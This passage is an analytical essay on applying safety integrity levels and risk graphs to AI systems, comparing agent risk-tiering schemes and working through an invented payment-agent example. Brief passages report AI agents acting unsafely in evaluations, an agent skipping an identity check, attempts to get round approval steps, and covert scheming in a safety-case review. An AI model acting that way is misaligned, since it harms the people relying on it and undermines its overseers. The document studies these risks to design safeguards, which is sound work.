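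Ladkin objects that the technical report does not fit every system. It describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, for example to make a prediction. His counterexample is adaptive control, in which a network changes the commands that go to the machine. After a DC-10 lost its flight controls over Iowa in 1989, NASA flew an MD-11 in which a neural network turned the pilot's ordinary inputs into engine thrust. That network also continued to learn in flight, which the table allows only at level D. He also notes that the document contains no requirements, although courts may still treat it as a guide to good practice. According to a slide by Simkin (2021), the work was always meant to continue as a technical specification, which can set requirements. The successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440.

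### Keeping the AI outside the safety function

Braband and Schäbe see only two ways to avoid an extensive safety assessment of the AI. Either its errors have no critical consequences, or a simple conventional system with the necessary SIL checks its decisions and blocks every dangerous one. In the second case, safety depends entirely on the simple system.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and displays the result to operators. A separate emergency shutdown system with a conventional logic controller performs the safety function. The designers therefore put the AI at level D, where existing methods apply. This classification holds as long as the plant takes no credit for the display elsewhere. If the assessment team chose PA because the display would help people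 escape, the AI would have lowered the SIL of the shutdown system.

A simple check is possible when a simple measurement, such as the pressure in the vessel, separates safe conditions from dangerous ones. The same hydrogen paper notes that a conventional controller may be unable to handle unstructured data in tasks such as image segmentation, in which software divides a picture into objects. No simple measurement can establish whether a shape at the roadside is a child, for example, so this approach works least well for the tasks where AI is most useful.

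### Cars

The car industry relies heavily on such images, and it sets integrity levels without a demand rate. Its functional safety standard, ISO 26262, rates severity from S1 to S3, exposure from E1 to E4 and controllability from C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reproduces a table in which the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower has no ASIL. The numbers can be added for the same reason as in the risk graph.

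Exposure here means how often the car is in a situation where a failure would be dangerous, not how often the failure occurs. The standard has no W, which makes sense for many of its hazards because they come from malfunctions of the car's own electronics. If the steering turns by itself, there was no earlier failure it was supposed to catch, so there is no demand to count.

ISO 26262 also lacks a risk target. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) criticises the standard for stating neither the acceptable risk behind each ASIL nor how much risk the required measures remove. By contrast, a company can calibrate an IEC risk graph to a chosen number of deaths. The paper argues that the omission did little harm for driver assistance, because the human driver's ability to take over served as a stand-in for acceptable risk. A driverless car has no such stand-in. Without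 a driver, a hazard rated S3, E4 and C1 could move from C1 to C3, which would raise it from ASIL B to ASIL D.

AI can also cause harm when nothing has malfunctioned. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds, according to Ladkin. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking system. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from functions that work as designed but not well enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that AI components with no ASIL can still contribute to such harm, so a low rating under ISO 26262 is no reason to skip the ISO 21448 assessment. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* covers inadequate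 AI outputs as well as design errors and random hardware errors.

Car makers can also split a demanding requirement between components. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* notes that two independent ASIL B components can together meet ASIL D. Independence is hard to achieve with AI, because two neural networks trained on the same photographs may both miss the same unusual pedestrian, which would be another common cause failure.

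### Levels made for AI

Several groups have tried to rebuild the link between rigour and integrity for learned components. Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke of CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, propose adding data preparation, model training and model deployment as three phases of development. Developers would test the output of each phase for properties such as robustness, and more effective test methods would justify a higher ASIL. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that estimates which SIL a system containing AI can achieve and explains the result. Both approaches work in the opposite direction to the risk graph, from the evidence to the level a system has achieved.

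*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) discusses new tables of AI safety measures for each SIL. At a given SIL, these measures should work as well for AI as the traditional ones do for programmed software. The paper describes this as doubtful in practice, giving the SIL 4 target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands as an example. It recommends assurance cases instead, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. An assurance case can deal with the weaknesses of one model in one setting, but writing and judging one takes more work than following a table.

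*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI-SIL that combines the ordinary SIL with the complexity of the AI's task. Two functions that both need SIL 2 show why complexity matters. One network reads a single pressure signal and decides whether to close a valve, while another watches a factory floor through a camera and stops a robot when a person comes near. The permitted failure probability is the same for both, but the second network faces far more varied situations, so its developers have much more to prove.

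A complex task makes reliability harder to demonstrate but does not change how much reliability the hazard requires, so an AI-SIL is not a stricter SIL. If an engineer converted a higher AI-SIL into a lower PFD, the camera system would get a tighter failure target than the risk graph set, even though the robot was no more dangerous.

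## Using the four parameters to tier AI systems

No published scheme appears to apply all four risk graph parameters to AI systems in general. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a scheme for rating the ways engineers use large language models. In comparing the scheme with IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, it matches the impact of a wrong output to severity, the model's autonomy to controllability, and the scale of use to exposure. But users of the scheme score only impact and autonomy, on a grid that gives four risk levels. Without a demand rate, a model that makes a bad mistake once a year gets the same rating as one that makes it every hour.

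*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies the car industry's three factors to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as used inside the company. The reviewers rated severity at the highest level because Google DeepMind's safety argument was about severe harm. They considered exposure substantial, even if only Google DeepMind's own staff use the model, and controllability uncertain, because an AI that pursued its own goals would do so covertly. They concluded that the argument needs the kind of evidence that car and aircraft makers reserve for their most critical systems. They reached this conclusion by reasoning, without assigning classes such as S3 or E4 and looking up the level in a table.

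*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives a similar-looking formula, in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. The multiplication sign only means that the factors interact, so nobody can calculate a tier from the formula.

### Tiers, scores and yes-or-no questions

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, comes closest to the risk graph in purpose. It defines tiers by expected harm and attaches mitigations to each tier in advance. In its example, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. It recommends defining tiers with numbers wherever possible, with scenarios where numbers don't work, and with capability tests where scenarios don't work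 either.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of advanced AI usually add protection when a model's abilities pass a threshold, which shows that harm is possible but often leaves out the circumstances that make it likely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes developers' capability levels as a potential counterpart to the SIL. The two are only loosely alike, since a SIL specifies how reliable a protection must be, while a capability level describes what a model can do. These developers also tend not to state a tolerable risk, which calibration would require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance and recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

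Several groups have published scoring schemes for AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest. ARC also includes an average score, but it can never decide the tier, because an agent that averages 1.5 must already have at least one score of 2 or more. The worst score therefore decides the tier, whereas on the risk graph low exposure can compensate for a severe consequence. Liu and colleagues reject such compensation on principle because they think it hides serious risks.

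Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, use a formula for agents at financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, from 1 to 10, and A is autonomy, from 1 to 5. T is the sum of the scores for the agent's tools, capped at 20, where a tool that only reads internal data scores 0.5 and one that can wire money scores 5. A total score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in Tier 1, the highest tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in Tier 3. The paper's trade execution agent has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13, so its total is 30 + 5.2 = 35.2, which is in Tier 1. The cap sensibly limits how much a large number of low-scoring tools can raise the total. An agent with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3.

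Each step on the risk graph means about ten times the risk, whichever parameter it belongs to, but a point in this formula has no fixed meaning. One more level of autonomy adds 6 points to an agent with an impact of 10 but only 1.2 points to one with an impact of 2, while a tool that can wire money adds 2 points to either. The impact scale scores the most harmful agent only ten times as high as the least harmful one, although the possible losses may differ a millionfold. An impact of 10 also assumes that no human confirms the action, which the autonomy score counts again. The cut-offs are 75% and 40% of the maximum score, so a company that decided to accept only a tenth as much loss would have nothing in the formula to adjust.

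Averages can also hide a serious problem. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) converts a weighted average to a score out of 100 and suggests automatic approval below 30. With ten equally weighted dimensions, the worst possible score on one and zero on the others gives 10, which is labelled "low", although the paper also calculates the spread of the scores so that a reviewer can spot such outliers.

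In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) multiply risk factors, as the graph does. They define an agent's expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its "blast radius", meaning how far the harm spreads. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but wrote in a personal capacity, stress that all their figures are illustrative and leave calibration as an open problem.

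The EU's AI Act takes a different approach from all of these, with classes that the European Commission presents as a pyramid running from unacceptable through high and limited to minimal risk. Gil Gasiola's *Rebuilding the pyramid* redraws the classification as a chain of yes-or-no questions, beginning with whether the product meets the legal definition of an AI system. It drops "limited risk", because the transparency duties apply alongside the other classes, and adds a class for systems in critical areas that pose no significant risk. The diagram branches like the risk graph, but each branch is a legal test and each endpoint is a set of rules. Classifying a system this way doesn't require an estimate of how often it would do harm, and doesn't establish how reliable a safeguard must be.

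### An agent that makes payments

The following example uses invented figures. A company lets an AI agent make about 100,000 supplier payments a year. The hazard is that the agent sends a large sum to the wrong account and the company cannot get it back. The safety function is a payment gate, a separate conventional program that blocks any payment to an account that is not on an approved list.

To set the ranges for C, the company converts the probable deaths in the IEC example into money at £10 million per life, the figure Wass used for high-hazard plants.

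| Parameter | Meaning here | Ranges | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Loss from one wrong payment | CA: below £100,000; CB: up to £1 million; CC: up to £10 million; CD: more | CB, because the bank limits payments to £500,000 |
| F | Share of the time the agent can reach the account | FA: below 10%; FB: 10% or more | FB, because the agent works day and night |
| P | Chance of recovering the money if the gate fails | PA: an alert, an independent way to recall the payment, and enough time; PB: anything less | PB, because payments settle in seconds |
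| W | Wrong payments of this size per year without the gate | W1: below 0.1; W2: 0.1 to 1; W3: 1 to 10 | W2, assuming one every two years |

The path CB, FB, PB ends in row X4, where W2 gives SIL 2. The formula gives the same level if the company tolerates such a loss once in 1,000 years, because the gate's probability of failure on demand may then be at most 0.001 / (1 × 1 × 0.5), or 0.002. But a company might reasonably accept losing £500,000 once in a century, since nobody dies. The limit would then be 0.02, and SIL 1 would be enough.

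At SIL 2, the gate may let through at most one in 500 of the wrong payments that reach it. By the rule of thumb for failure-free trials, it would have to block 1,500 realistic wrong payments in a row to show this with 95% confidence. The agent must not be able to edit the list of approved accounts, and the gate should not be a second copy of the agent's model, which could accept the same forged invoice. Braband and Schäbe describe this kind of simple conventional check. It works for account numbers but can't detect an invoice from a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, so that hazard needs its own assessment and safeguard.

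The scoring schemes do not give the failure probability that the gate must achieve. Liu and colleagues put their sample payment agent in Tier 2, the middle tier, after giving it a 1 for "action authority". Their own rubric reserves a 1 for agents that only read or advise. It gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, which would have put the agent in Tier 3. Under the formula of Narayanan and Nagaraj, an agent with an impact of 10 and full autonomy is in Tier 1 whatever tools it has. Either result calls for more tests and more oversight.

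Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention, not detection or recovery, can control irreversible harm. Their argument assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. If review blocks the action with probability q, they say, the remaining harm is multiplied by 1 − q. For a payment gate, 1 − q is the probability of failure on demand, which a SIL limits.

### Consequence and exposure

The bank's limit keeps C simple for the payment agent, but a general-purpose model has no such limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that if there is even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". The graph would class this as CD, the same as two deaths. In the formula, the tolerable frequency falls towards zero, so no safeguard is reliable enough. The paper instead uses the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable,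 which requires a judgement about cost that the graph does not include.

A company could instead put a figure on the worst case it is assessing. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found no definition of "severe harm" in it, so they had to define the term themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

Another problem is that different kinds of harm have no common unit. A customer service agent, for example, might lose money, reveal medical records and give dangerous advice. The company could follow IEC's approach of using separate graphs for people, the environment and assets. It would assess each kind of harm separately and build the system to meet the strictest result. Some harms are hard to assess even this way. Caputo and colleagues think that damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment may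 be inherently qualitative.

F does little to distinguish AI systems from one another, because a service that runs all day is always FB. Redefining F as the number of users, as the exposure category of Otten and colleagues suggests, would raise the level of popular systems twice for the same reason, since C already includes the number of people harmed and W already rises with the number of tasks.

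F does not account for the faults that copies of one model share. If 1,000 companies use the same model to pay invoices, one forged invoice could fool all 1,000 agents in the same week. This is common cause failure on the demand side, and it undermines the main defence of the risk graph's coarseness, that errors average out over many independent hazards. Nagaraj and Lee prove, for their mathematical model, that adding agents built on a shared model does not average away the risk from a shared shock. In their simulation, ignoring that bad conditions tend to raise several risk factors together understated the expected loss by a factor of 2.1. The risk graph has the same weakness because it multiplies its parameters as though they were independent.

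### Avoidance and demand rate

For P, the strict conditions of IEC 61511 are useful, especially the requirement for an alert, because an AI agent's mistakes may go unnoticed. Suppose an AI purchasing agent orders the wrong parts and nobody notices until the invoice arrives two months later. The supplier would have cancelled the order on the first day, but without an alert the company cannot claim PA. A company should claim PA only if it has shown, for instance by planting errors, that its staff notice bad actions while they can still reverse them.

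W varies widely with the model and the situation. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tests 20 models as agents and records how often they act unsafely. The leading models have the lowest rates, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, have the highest. The table applies some of these rates to 100,000 tasks a year, with the same target of one loss in 1,000 years. The assumption that one unsafe action in 100 would send a large payment to the wrong account is only illustrative.

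| Models and tasks | Unsafe rate | Unsafe actions a year | Hazardous demands a year | Share the gate may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at best, with a safe way to do the task | 5.4% | 5,400 | 54 | 1 in 54,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all tasks | 16.9% | 16,900 | 169 | 1 in 169,000 |
| Leading models at worst, with no safe way to do the task | 40.0% | 40,000 | 400 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Open-weight models at worst, all tasks | 52.0% | 52,000 | 520 | 1 in 520,000 |

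All four exceed one demand a year, which is the boundary between IEC's two scales, and are beyond the W3 column. At this volume, even an agent with the lowest rate would stay in low demand mode only if at most one of its 5,400 unsafe actions were hazardous.

Above the boundary, a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour. One loss in 1,000 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, at the strict end of SIL 2, in every row of the table. But the share of bad payments that the gate may miss differs almost tenfold between the first row and the last. This would matter less for a shut-off valve, which breaks at much the same rate however many demands there are. A payment rule with a gap fails every time a payment fits the gap, so more demands mean more losses. Anyone who uses the hourly scale for a software gate therefore has to test the gate at the demand rate of the particular model behind it.

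In *AURA-Eval*, the leading models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases when a safe way to do the task existed, and in 26.8% to 40.0% when none did. The scenarios may not match ordinary work, but the difference implies that a company whose agent often receives tasks it cannot do safely would have a much higher W than one that gives the same model clear instructions.

Many breaches also do no harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an airline agent that skips an identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so nothing bad happens, but an impostor who guessed a reference could get in the same way. Counting every skipped check as a demand would overstate W, but a count of only the harmful ones would be too low as soon as an impostor noticed the shortcut.

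### Two limits on borrowing safety methods

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argues that one reason safety methods may not carry over to AI is that many of them assume random failures, whereas an AI system's failures are systematic. She considers it infeasible to measure software safety through random failures.

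She mainly criticizes techniques that examine hardware parts, but she recommends system-level methods that rate severity and likelihood. The risk graph is a method of this kind. Of its four parameters, only W depends on how the AI fails. A rate measured for W holds only while the model and its tasks stay the same, and as Narayanan and Nagaraj note, an outside provider can replace the model without any change at the company that uses it.

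Khlaaf's other limit is more serious for general-purpose models. Nobody can assess a system's risk without knowing where and how people will use it, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to assess them all. A risk graph can therefore tier a particular use of a model, but not the model itself. The payment example could be tiered only because the task, the account and the spending limit were known. The same model might also draft emails, which would be rated CA, or control a chemical plant, which would be rated CD. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly, from driverless cars.

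### Bands or explicit numbers

Within a defined use, the graph has two advantages over the scoring schemes. First, assessors must make and record four separate judgements, so a critic who thinks the company could recover the money can challenge PB without reopening the other three. Second, the graph ties each tier to a required amount of protection. ARC's highest tier requires measures such as third-party validation and continuous monitoring, but assessors don't have to state how much risk these remove. However, the graph is coarse. The range of residual risk that Gulland calculated for a single path would be at least as wide for AI.

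The alternative is to model the risk with explicit numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), from SaferAI, defines risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. For the payment agent, a forged invoice, a misread account number and an attempt to get round an approval step would be three scenarios, each with its own likelihood and loss, whereas the risk graph combines them into a single W.

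In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025), of the HSE, gives an example by adapting layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to a driverless factory vehicle. In the example, a navigation error happens once in ten years. The anomaly-detection software, the operator's remote override and the emergency stop button each fail one time in ten, and a separate laser-based system fails one time in 100. Together, these four protections reduce the collision rate to one in a million years, a tenth of the target rate.

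Chambers warns that the anomaly detector may miss the same problems as the main AI if both were trained on similar data. Without credit for the detector, the result only just meets the target. The remote override and the stop button also depend on an operator noticing the problem. If they count as one protection, the result is ten times worse than the target. Readers can see both assumptions of independence here, change them and recalculate the result, whereas a risk graph would have hidden them inside W.

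Explicit models still need a likelihood for each scenario, and few are available for AI. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a good place to start, because organisations already report attacks, but they expect the error margins for some other risks to be unacceptably large. Even the payment agent's likelihood would be difficult to establish. Suppose it made 100,000 payments in its first year without a serious mistake. The company could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below three in 100,000, or three a year, which is still W3. Showing that the agent belongs in W2 would take three faultless years without a change of model.
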